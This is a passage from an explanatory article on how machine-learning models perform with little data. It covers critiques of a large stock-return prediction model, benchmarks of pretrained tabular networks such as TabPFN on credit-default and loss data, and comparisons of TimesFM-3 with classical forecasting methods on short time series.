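Most of the 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio, change slowly, so recent months are usually the most similar to the present and their returns get the largest weights. This is a momentum strategy, which buys after prices rise. When the variables have been volatile, the distances grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Such volatility often comes before or during recessions, which would explain why the model reduced its holdings in time for them.

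With decades of data, the same calculation would be more useful, because it would find past periods that resembled the present, such as times with a similar dividend-price ratio, and average the returns that followed. A 12-month window contains no such periods.

### Reversals and scrambled predictors

Nagel built a simple rule that imitates the large model. It takes a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with weights falling steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides it by the average variance of the 15 variables over the same months. It has no coefficients to fit. Nagel compared the rule's information ratio with that of the 12,000-feature model, fitted without a penalty, on the actual data and on two altered versions.

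| Data | 12,000 features | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, the simple rule did better than the model. After Nagel controlled for the returns of the market and the simple rule, the model's information ratio dropped to 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

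For the second row, he added artificial noise to the returns so that rises tended to follow falls. A method that learned from its training data should have picked up this pattern, or at least stopped betting on momentum, especially since last month's return was one of its inputs. The model kept betting on momentum and lost money. The loss had a t-statistic of only −1.8, and the added noise made the reversals hard for any method to detect in 12 months. But the algebra predicts the direction of the bet, and a model that had merely failed to learn would not be expected to bet the wrong way so consistently.

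For the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each variable's monthly surprises. This removed most of the variables' information about future returns but kept their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The model did nearly as well as before.

Kelly and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They compared their strategy with a standard 12-month momentum strategy, and it still earned significant extra returns. When they removed one variable at a time, they found that the most useful variables were the least persistent, such as last month's market and bond returns. But unlike Nagel's rule, their momentum benchmark did not adjust for the volatility of the predictors.

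Nagel also calculated how much any model could learn from 12 months. He took the best case for a large model, in which it contains exactly the right inputs, and assumed the signal strength that Kelly and colleagues had used in their examples. With 12,000 equally important, uncorrelated inputs, the annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.017. Without noise, it would be about 0.10, still far below the reported figures. Twelve examples reveal the true rule in only 12 of 12,000 directions, and this fraction is the n/p in the formula for excess error. The calculation isn't a strict limit on the actual model, because thousands of features made from 15 variables are highly correlated, and the signal could lie in a few directions that 12 months reveal. However, Nagel points out that slow-moving variables cover even fewer directions than independent ones would.

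He criticizes the use of tiny samples, not large models in general. He notes that a related model that ranks individual stocks had a higher Sharpe ratio with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if it were learning something.

### Adding an intercept

The model of Kelly and colleagues had no intercept, the constant that lets a regression predict the average when its inputs are uninformative. As the ridge penalty grows, such a model's forecasts shrink towards zero, but the investor's positions keep their relative sizes. The positions end up proportional to a sum of past returns, each weighted by how similar its month was to the current one, so even a model with an extreme penalty follows a momentum rule.

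Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, added an unpenalised intercept, as is standard practice. With this intercept, the forecast approaches the average return over the training window as the penalty grows. They proved that if the features have no predictive power, this average is the best forecast in large samples. Elmore and Strauss (2025) independently found a correlation of 97.5% between heavily penalised random-feature forecasts and the 12-month average.

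Guo and colleagues compared the Sharpe ratios of the resulting strategies over 12-month windows:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Follow the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty from cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

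The large model and the 12-month average both beat the market before 1975 and lost to it afterwards. With z = 1,000, their returns had a correlation of 0.97 over the whole period. After Guo and colleagues controlled for the 12-month average, none of the three large models earned a significant extra return in any period. They also replaced the features in each training window with those from a randomly chosen stretch of the same length, so the features no longer matched the returns. The Sharpe ratio from the real features was at the 33rd percentile of 100 such trials, so most of the mismatched sets did better.

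The intercept also affects whether size helps. According to Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, two earlier critiques found that with an intercept, performance gets worse instead of better as features are added. One of them, by Daniel Buncic, also averaged the forecasts over many random draws of the features before measuring performance, and Nagel reports that the advantage of size disappeared in that test too. Kelly and Semyon Malamud object that an average of many small models is in effect a large model, which is reasonable because averaging combines all their features.

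### Relationships that change

Every formula so far assumes that the rule stays the same between the training and test periods. Coqueret and Laguerre worked out what happens if it does not. In the smallest-norm formula, the missed signal ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) becomes

‖β_new‖² + (n/p)(‖β_new − β_old‖² − ‖β_new‖²)

where β_old and β_new are the true coefficients during training and testing. Training on the old relationship helps only if the change is smaller than the new coefficients themselves. If all the coefficients switched sign, the change would be four times as large as the new signal, and the model would do worse than always predicting zero. With 1,000 features per example, however, the factor n/p cuts both the harm and the benefit to a thousandth. When all the inputs matter equally, a very large model is protected from changing relationships mainly because it has learned so little about them.

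Coqueret and Laguerre also reran the market strategy over 15-year periods, which they considered a realistic horizon for an investor. Its average return was 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. An investor who chose a strategy from a long backtest could therefore have earned very different returns from the backtest average. Making the features respond more sharply to the variables gave steadier results, but the average return fell towards zero.

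### The reply and the limits to learning

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the critiques have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of coefficients, from its effective complexity after shrinkage. One piece of their evidence, described by Nagel, is a placebo test in which they generated artificial variables with the same persistence as the real ones but constant volatility. The large model did not work with these variables, although it should have if persistence alone produced the profits.

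Nagel answers that constant volatility removes the part of the mechanism that shrinks positions in turbulent times, so his explanation also predicts the failure. His scrambled variables kept the changing volatility, and the strategy remained profitable. The two tests are compatible, and together they suggest that the volatility of the variables matters more than their direction. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud regard rules based on predictor volatility as a better summary of the model than momentum. One such rule ignores past returns and holds more of the market when the variables have been calm. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 over the full period in Guo and colleagues' tests. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model discovered that calm periods are good times to hold shares or would have held more shares then anyway because of its similarity formula. Nagel's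 algebra supports the second explanation for 12-month windows, because the weights do not depend on the returns.

Kelly and Malamud have since made a different case for hidden predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, start from the fact that a forecast made of weighted past outcomes also contains their noise. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test months. In large samples, the forecast's squared error should be at least σ²(1 + L). A plain average of 12 returns has weights of 1/12, so L is 0.083 and the noise should add 8.3% to the error. If that average nevertheless has the same error as always predicting zero, it must contain enough signal to make up the difference. The bound on the predictability that a perfect model could achieve is

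true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

which is 7.7% in this example, apart from sampling error. For US market returns, Chen and colleagues put the minimum at 20%, compared with the 1–2% that the best models achieve.

With that much signal, an investor who could see all of it would typically have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times that of holding the market. The bound also assumes that the noise has the same variance every month and is unrelated to the predictors. But stock markets have calm and turbulent periods, and Nagel showed that this kind of model gives larger weights to returns when the variables are calm. If returns are calmer then too, the forecast picks up less noise than the bound assumes, and the bound overstates the hidden signal. Rescaling returns by their recent volatility reduces this problem but may not remove it.

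Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard variables have no real forecasting power, while Chen and colleagues conclude that they have a great deal, but that existing methods cannot extract it. It is not yet clear from the data who is right, but both sides now accept that small samples severely limit what a large model can learn. This makes it harder to attribute the 12-month results to learning from those 12 months.

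### How flexible the large model is

Effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the training data. For ridge regression, the formula has the same form as Wilson's effective dimensionality, plus 1 for the intercept. An unpenalised linear model has as many effective degrees of freedom as coefficients, and a plain average has 1.

When Guo and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the penalty for the 12,000-feature model, the median penalty was about 2.5 with 12 months of data, 21 with 60 months and 41 with 120 months. In 48% of the 12-month windows, cross-validation picked the largest penalty available. Each of those choices rested on a single validation month, so an individual choice means little, but overall they tend towards a model that barely departs from an average.

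This makes the result a weak exception to the usual pattern of networks losing to parametric models on small samples. The network's first layer never trained, and the rest behaved much like a short formula. Its inductive bias came from the similarity function, which favours recent returns in a short window, and from a preference for small coefficients, which ridge regularisation strengthened. That bias happened to suit the US market before the 1970s.

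The unpenalised regression on the 15 raw variables had 800 times fewer coefficients but was much less restrained. With 12 examples, its squared forecasting error was almost 100 times that of predicting no change. The number of coefficients was therefore a poor guide to how freely either model could fit the noise.

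## Credit risk and other small tables

A lender gets one example from every loan it has made, while a forecaster of the monthly stock market gets twelve new examples a year. The lender keeps its examples in a table, with a row for each borrower and columns for facts such as income, debts and years in the current job. Credit tables usually have between ten and about a hundred columns, and from a few hundred to several hundred thousand rows.

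Lenders want two predictions from such a table. The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a fixed period, and the loss given default is the share of the loan the lender then fails to recover. Multiplying the two by the amount owed gives the expected loss, which affects the interest rate and how much capital a bank must hold. A loan of €10,000 with an 18% probability of default and a 45% loss given default has an expected loss of €810.

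The standard formula for defaults is logistic regression, which adds up a score and converts it into a probability:

score = −1.5 + 0.04 × (debts as a percentage of income) − 0.2 × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With these made-up coefficients, a borrower with debts of 30% of income and six years in the job has a score of −1.5 and a default probability of 18%. If the debts rise to 40% of income, the score rises to −1.1 and the probability to 25%. The formula multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, 1.49, for every borrower whose debts rise by ten percentage points of income. If debt is more dangerous for people who have just changed jobs, the modeller has to notice this and add a term. The corresponding formula for the loss given default is an ordinary linear regression.

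Boosted trees, the method behind the winning M5 entry, find such patterns without help. One small tree might split borrowers at a debt level of 40% and then at two years in the job, and give each group its own score. CatBoost is a popular boosted-tree program.

### Defaults per column

A credit table can be small even when it has many rows, if few loans default. In logistic regression, a loan with default probability P contributes information about the coefficients in proportion to P(1 − P). Over 5,000 loans that each have a 2% chance of default, P(1 − P) adds up to 98, close to the 100 expected defaults. Statisticians therefore measure sample size in events per variable, the number of defaults (or deaths, in medicine) divided by the number of inputs.

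Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, used this measure to compare logistic regression with more flexible methods on medical data. They copied the records of three groups of patients until each group had between 17,000 and 26,000 rows. They then fitted a model to each group and drew new outcomes from its predicted probabilities, so they knew the true rule behind the outcomes. They did this in turn with logistic regression, a single decision tree, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest as the fitted model. Each time, they trained every method on increasingly large samples, with 100 repetitions at each size.

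Van der Ploeg and colleagues mainly measured optimism, the gap between a model's AUC on its own training data and its AUC on new patients. Logistic regression usually had a stable AUC and little optimism by 20 to 50 events per variable. The networks, support vector machines and random forests often still had optimism above 0.01 at more than 200 events per variable. They concluded that flexible methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

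That figure measures how long a method takes to stabilise, not where its learning curve crosses that of logistic regression. The random forests had high optimism but predicted new patients about as well as logistic regression did. The study also used default settings where possible, so stronger regularisation might have helped the networks. How much worse the simpler formula did depended on the true relationship in the data. When a network had generated the outcomes and the methods had all the training data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.762 against the network's 0.802 for patients with brain injuries, but 0.802 against 0.804 for patients with head and neck cancer.

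### Why networks trained from scratch lost to trees

On all but the smallest tables, the main alternative to neural networks was boosted trees. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared the two with careful tuning and attributed the trees' advantage to three features of tables.

Many columns are uninformative. A loan application might record the branch's fax number, and a decision tree ignores it by never splitting on it. A fully connected network starts with weights on every column and has to learn from the data which ones to discount.

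Default risk can also change abruptly. If a lender refuses to refinance anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, defaults may jump at that point. A decision tree can reproduce the jump with one split, while a neural network has to approximate it with a steep continuous curve.

Finally, each column means something on its own. "Income" and "age" are more sensible starting points than 0.6 × income + 0.8 × age, but a fully connected network cannot use this, because its standard training treats rotated inputs the same as the originals. Trees can, because they split on one column at a time, and rotating the data makes their predictions much worse. By Ng's theorem, the network's insensitivity to rotation also makes useless columns more harmful.

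### Learning to predict from synthetic tables

Pretraining can bias a network towards rules like those found in tabular data before it processes any real table. *Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 2022 paper by Samuel Müller and co-authors. These networks are called prior-fitted networks, and TabPFN was the first one for tables.

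TabPFN's developers began with a program that generates random prediction problems. On each run, the program draws a rule from a wide distribution of rules, called the prior, and uses it to fill in a table of inputs and outcomes. In the first TabPFN, some rules were neural networks with random weights. Others were random structural causal models, in which each variable is a noisy function of some of the others.

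The program then hides the outcomes of some rows. A transformer receives the complete rows and the inputs of the incomplete ones, and gives a probability for each possible value of every hidden outcome. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the true values. The program repeats this for millions of tables, drawing a new rule for each. After training, the weights stay fixed. A lender supplies a table of past borrowers as the complete rows and a new applicant as the incomplete one, and the transformer returns a probability of default.

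A toy prior with only two rules shows what the network learns. Under rule A, tenants and homeowners both default 20% of the time. Under rule B, 35% of tenants and 5% of homeowners default. The program picks each rule half of the time. Suppose a table has two tenants, one of whom defaulted, and two homeowners who both repaid. The probability of those outcomes is

rule A: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.102

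rule B: 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.205

Rule B makes the table twice as likely, so about two-thirds of the synthetic tables that look like this one come from rule B. Among the hidden tenants in those tables, the share who default is ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 35% = 30%, and among the hidden homeowners it is 10%. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true outcome, and the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency. The network's best predictions for this table are therefore 30% for the tenant and 10% for the homeowner. A network trained from scratch on the four rows until it fitted them would predict 50% and 0%.

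Those answers are what Bayesian statistics prescribes. In general, for a table D and a new row with inputs x, the penalty is lowest at

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

where φ is a rule. The formula averages the predictions of all the rules in the prior, weighting each rule by how probable it is given the table. The network never computes this integral. It learns a shortcut from tables to predictions, and it would match the integral exactly only with unlimited synthetic tables, a large enough network and perfect training.

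This averaging supplies the structure that a scratch-trained network lacks. TabPFN-3, the May 2026 version, has 53 million weights for classification, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by its maker, Prior Labs. None of them is fitted to the lender's table, so a different sample of borrowers changes only the evidence about which rules are plausible. The number of weights may matter little. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the transformer layers in eight such networks with a simple linear step, and the median loss of AUC was at most 0.002.

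The prior can also be wrong. If the toy example had ten times as many borrowers in the same proportions, rule B would have a probability of 99.9%, and the prediction for tenants would stay at 35% even though half of them had defaulted. More data do not fix this misspecification because the prior contains no rule with a higher rate. Real priors are far broader, but Baesens and colleagues warn that borrowers and recoveries may still differ systematically from anything the generator produces.

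Developers can therefore fix a weakness by changing the synthetic data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) found in *TabPFN* that adding uninformative columns hurt their network, as it did ordinary neural networks, but had little effect on a boosted-tree method. They suggested adding more such columns to the prior. Later developers added missing values, categories such as type of employment, and rules made of decision trees, which produce sharp jumps. The first TabPFN handled at most 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while TabPFN-3 can take a million rows with 200 columns.

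Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined how the second version of TabPFN makes predictions from a table. At a late layer, it gives most of the weight to a handful of the rows with known outcomes, and a weighted vote of those outcomes closely reproduces its final answer. When the researchers made the network weight all the rows equally at that layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. The large stock market model also used a weighted sum of past outcomes, but its weights came from a fixed similarity formula that did not use the returns. TabPFN learned its measure of similarity from millions of tables, and its input includes the known outcomes, so it can adjust the measure to each table.

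### Pretrained networks on credit data

Baesens and colleagues tested these networks on 14 loan-default datasets, with 1,000 to 532,428 loans each, and seven loan-loss datasets, the smallest with 594 loans. They tuned the trees and the scratch-trained networks on validation data but used the pretrained networks without tuning. The table gives average results from five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Defaults: AUC | Losses: R² |
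|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2, another prior-fitted network | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| Best network trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.450 |
| Standard network trained from scratch | 0.740 | 0.390 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| First TabPFN | 0.703 | – |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 default datasets, by 0.0148 on average, and on six of the seven loss datasets, by 0.049. It beat the formula on all 21 datasets. The lead over CatBoost on defaults is consistent but small. A Bayesian test that treated differences below 0.01 as unimportant gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better and a 43% probability that the two were practically equal.

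The best network trained from scratch matched CatBoost at predicting defaults, so the 2022 conclusion about such networks no longer holds for these datasets, most of which are large. But pretraining alone does not guarantee good results. The first TabPFN did worse than logistic regression, perhaps partly because it was built for tables of up to 1,000 rows. Another pretrained network, Mitra, had the lowest R² of all 27 methods at predicting losses, at 0.166.

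Contamination of the kind Gorla and Puduppully found in Tabula-8B is unlikely to explain the lead. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 trained only on synthetic tables, which cannot contain a lender's loans, although their developers may have made design choices with public datasets in mind. Two other networks in the comparison did train on real tables, and Baesens and colleagues found three of their own loan-default datasets among those tables. Neither network ranked in the top three at predicting defaults or losses.

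The two datasets on which CatBoost won were large, with 307,511 and 58,862 loans. TabPFN-3's AUC for predicting defaults was 4.4% higher than CatBoost's with 1,225 loans, 4.5% higher with 5,960, and only 0.4% higher with 150,000. Its R² for predicting losses was 49.5% higher with 594 loans and 2.9% lower with 58,862. But datasets of different sizes also differ in other ways, and the largest gain in AUC, 5.9%, was on a dataset of 100,000 loans.

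### Shrinking the same tables

To isolate the effect of dataset size, Baesens and colleagues took the nine default datasets with at least 30,000 loans and cut each one down to 100 loans in steps of 25. They did the same for four loss datasets, from 4,600 loans to 100 in steps of 10. Each smaller sample was a subset of the larger one. Every method received the same rows and ran with default settings.

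| Loans | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (AUC), 750 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Defaults (AUC), 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 | – |
| Losses (R²), 130 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
| Losses (R²), 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.550 | – |

The cut to 750 loans came before the split into training and test data, so at most 600 were left for training. One dataset has 47 columns and a default rate of 24.6%, which gives about three defaults per column. Another has 10 columns and a rate of 6.7%, which gives about four. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that even logistic regression needs at least 20 per column. With 750 loans, logistic regression trailed CatBoost by only 0.004, so if their learning curves cross, they probably do so near or below that size. The exact point is hard to find because the results for the smallest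 default samples were noisy.

Logistic regression also trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.027. Sample size alone does not explain this result, because it would favor a formula with 11 or 48 coefficients over a network with 53 million weights.

The effect of pretraining is clearer for losses. With 130 loans, TabPFN-3 had an R² of 0.449, about the same as linear regression's best at any size up to 4,600. This is partly because linear regression is misspecified for this task. Lenders often recover either nearly all of a loan or nearly none of it, and a straight line predicts something in between. According to an earlier version of the study, the second TabPFN predicts a probability for each of many narrow ranges of the loss, so it can represent two separate peaks.

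The experiment did not include a network trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how far one would fall behind on 750 loans. A small sample from a large consumer portfolio may be easier to predict than a portfolio that is small because it is unusual, such as loans to shipping companies. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the pretrained networks produced the gain. Baesens and colleagues list the prior, the architecture, the internal data preparation and the averaging of several predictions as possible causes, and note that current networks differ in most of these at once.

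They also varied the number of defaults by removing defaulted loans from six large datasets until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%. At the lowest rate, a portfolio that started with 30,000 loans had fewer than 75 defaults. The pretrained networks had the highest AUC throughout, and TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost widened as defaults became rarer. This fits the idea that the number of defaults is the limiting factor, although portfolios with naturally few defaults may behave differently.

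### Good rankings, biased probabilities

AUC measures only whether a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. To set interest rates, a lender also needs the probabilities to be right on average, and logistic regression did best at this, with an average prediction within 0.08 percentage points of the observed default rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average, and CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points. Default rates in the study averaged 22.1%, so a lender relying on TabPFN-3's raw probabilities would underestimate its expected losses by about 6%.

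One advantage of logistic regression is that, when fitted with an intercept in the usual way, its average predicted probability exactly equals the default rate in the training data. TabPFN-3 lacks this guarantee because its probabilities come from a network that has never been adjusted to the lender's portfolio.

Baesens and colleagues mention Platt scaling as a remedy. It fits a logistic regression, a small parametric model, with the network's score as its only input. The model has two constants to estimate, so it needs few defaults, but the lender has to set aside some loans to fit it.

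### Tables that are not independent draws

Prior Labs reports stronger results than the credit study. It says that TabPFN-3, in a single pass, outperformed every other model on TabArena, a collection of tables assembled by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues. The other models included tuned and combined ones. It also says that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows. A paid version that uses more computation on each table led all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, and by 420 on tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of pairwise comparisons, and 420 to about 92%. These figures come from Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN-3, and some of the people who built TabArena also worked on the model.

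TabArena, like most benchmarks, consists mainly of tables whose rows are independent draws from one source, known as IID data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a harder collection, BeyondArena, with tables of 100 to a million rows. In some, the test rows come later than the training rows. In others, the test rows belong to groups absent from the training data, such as a region where a bank has never lent. Pretrained networks dominated on small tables and on IID data, and remained competitive on time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. On grouped tables and on large ones, they lost to trees and to networks trained from scratch.

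The trouble prior-fitted networks have with groups may come from their training. In each synthetic table, the same rule generates the complete and incomplete rows, so the network learns to predict rows that resemble the ones it is given. Borrowers in a new region may follow a somewhat different rule, and ten loans from one region carry less information about another region than ten independent loans would. Unless the generator produces tables with such groups, training does not reward the network for allowing for them.

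The next version narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), another report from the model's makers, ranked the new version first overall on BeyondArena and ahead of TabPFN-3 on every type of table. Tuned combinations of ordinary networks trained from scratch still scored best on grouped, time-ordered and large tables. Their lead on large tables fits the usual learning curve. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on grouped and time-ordered data, which suggests that size accounted for much of the remaining gap. The makers evaluated grouped tables slightly differently from BeyondArena, and on some of them TabPFN-3.5 received a column identifying each row's group.

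Lenders have a similar problem with time, because they fit a model to past borrowers and apply it to future ones, sometimes in a different economy. They also observe repayment only for the applicants they accepted. The credit study used cross-validation within each dataset, which tests for neither problem, and Baesens and colleagues call for tests on later periods and on other lenders' loans.

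## Short time series and pretrained networks

A shop with two years of monthly sales for a product has too little data to train a network and barely enough to fit a seasonal formula. Pretraining on synthetic tables helped TabPFN-3 with small credit tables, and pretrained forecasters apply the same approach to time series. Users give the forecaster the history of a new series, just as they would give TabPFN-3 a table of past borrowers.

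### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that the model has 330 million weights and was trained on more than a trillion time points from real and synthetic series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) lists some of the real data, including Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 and Google search trends up to the end of 2022.

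The network first rescales each series, then cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values. Ten years of monthly sales fill three patches and three-quarters of a fourth, and the network ignores the empty space. Each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network processes much as a language model processes a piece of a word. Each token uses information from earlier tokens in the same series in some layers, and from related series, such as sales of other products, in others. The network adds placeholder tokens for the months to forecast and fills them all in at once. It predicts nine quantiles for each month, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the middle one is the point forecast.

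Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain how a pretrained network can suit a new series without changing its weights. An autoregression multiplies last month's value by the same coefficient whatever the history looks like, so each series needs its own estimate of that coefficient. A transformer uses the history itself to calculate how much each part of it should count. The same network can therefore give most weight to last December in a seasonal series and to recent months in a trending one.

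### Nine processes with known rules

The trillion training points may include public datasets, so Ebrahim and colleagues generated their own series from nine processes. Six were three non-seasonal ARIMA models, a seasonal ARIMA model, a seasonal exponential smoothing model, and an autoregression with changing volatility. The other three fall outside both the ARIMA and exponential smoothing families: a level that suddenly jumps, growth that flattens out along an S-curve, and sporadic demand with many months of no sales.

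For each process, they simulated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in total. Every method had to forecast the next 12 values. They fixed the design, methods and hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. Standard software chose the ARIMA and exponential smoothing variants automatically and was given the season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the observations.

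The nine processes and four lengths make 36 scenarios. The table shows each method's MASE divided by the lowest MASE in the same scenario. The last column leaves out the two seasonal scenarios with only 24 observations.

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst, without the two shortest seasonal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
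| Average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Last value, or same month last year | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 scenarios and ARIMA in 10. ARIMA was the only method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat overall, with 11 significant wins and 9 significant losses. TimesFM-3's low worst-case error would appeal most to a retailer with thousands of different series and no time to examine each one, but the licence for its weights rules out commercial use.

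The worst-case figures depend on the standard of comparison, and Ebrahim and colleagues chose this summary after seeing the forecasts. ARIMA's 2.22 comes from a scenario in which the best method repeated last year's values, having been told the length of the season. In a version with randomly varied parameters, the classical methods had to detect the season themselves, and the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA's worst ratio fell because the repeat-last-year rule had become much worse, which lowered the standard for every method, and not because ARIMA had improved in its worst scenario.

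The results also do not carry over to pretrained networks in general. Four others had worst ratios from 2.18 (TimesFM-2.5) to 3.06 (Amazon's Chronos-Bolt). On sporadic demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was at least 22% lower than the best general-purpose formula's, but always forecasting zero did even better.

### A correct formula that the data cannot support

Ebrahim and colleagues had predicted that, on data from the formulas' own model families, the formulas would have their largest lead at 24 observations, but the opposite happened. The table gives the MASE on the two seasonal processes.

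| True process | Observations | Same month last year | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| | 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| | 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| | 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
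| | 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With two seasonal cycles, exponential smoothing had 2.6 times the network's error on data that its own model family had generated. The software had the right formula available but never chose a seasonal version for these series. It selects among variants with the AICc, a small-sample form of the AIC, which adds this penalty to the misfit:

2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

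Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of fitted constants, including the noise variance. The simplest seasonal smoothing model for monthly data has 15 constants, and simple exponential smoothing has 3. With 24 observations, their penalties are 90 and 7.2. The misfit is n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, so the seasonal model is selected only if its squared error on the training months is about 32 times smaller than the simple model's. With 48 observations, its error needs to be only 2.2 times smaller, and the software chose a seasonal model for all of these series.

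A formula with the correct form is therefore useful only if the series is long enough to estimate its constants, as in the least-squares example with 30 coefficients. Repeating last year's values works with 24 observations because it has no constants to estimate.

Choosing the form of a model uses up data too. To measure this effect, Ebrahim and colleagues fitted ARIMA models that were given the true order (the number of each kind of term), so only the constants had to be estimated. These models beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios. On the simplest autoregression with 24 observations, the true-order model had an error of 1.35, TimesFM-3 had 1.42 and automatic ARIMA had 1.49. On the three ARIMA processes without a season, the automatic search raised the error by 10–14% at this length. In the seasonal case with 24 observations, most of the true-order fits failed to converge, so that scenario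 means little. TimesFM-3 beats automatic ARIMA on these short series because the search adds error, but nobody knows the true order for real sales data.

On the seasonal ARIMA data, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's once the series covered at least four seasonal cycles. TimesFM-3 also lost to the repeat-last-year rule on these data at every series length. Giving it the month of the year as an extra input mostly made its forecasts worse.

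Some of the differences in the table come from software. On the seasonal ARIMA data with 96 observations, the exponential smoothing program ended up with poor constants and had an error of 2.41, while another program had an error of 1.04. Both programs failed at 24 observations.

### Thirty datasets and six training sizes

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, looked for the number of training observations at which a classical method matches the best pretrained network on real data. Using 30 public datasets, they fitted four classical methods (ARIMA, exponential smoothing, boosted trees and a seasonal repeat of past values) to between 2% and 100% of each training set. The pretrained networks were versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and the smaller Lag-Llama, all used zero-shot.

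The networks led at every training size on 16 datasets. On six others, a classical method overtook them with at most 5% of the data (21 to 6,324 observations). On the other eight, a classical method needed between 20% and 100% of the data (24 to 22,177 observations) to overtake them, and on two of these the networks led again once the classical methods had all the data.

The six early cases were mostly smooth series that change little from one step to the next, such as exchange rates, weather and wind power. Simple extrapolation is hard to beat on such data. Seven of the eight late cases had fewer than 500 training observations. The study recommends a zero-shot network for any seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations, at least until more history accumulates. Ten datasets fit that description, and no classical method beat the networks on them with less than 20% of the history.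 But on six of the ten, the software could not fit any classical method to so little history.

The design limits what the study can show about short histories. Every method forecast from the full history, whatever the training size, so the networks' error curves are flat by construction. Smaller training sets only reduced the data for estimating the classical methods' constants. The study therefore measures how much data a classical method needs to match a network that already has the full history. On 10 of the 14 datasets where a classical method overtook the networks, it did so at the smallest training size on which the software could fit it, so the true break-even point may be lower.

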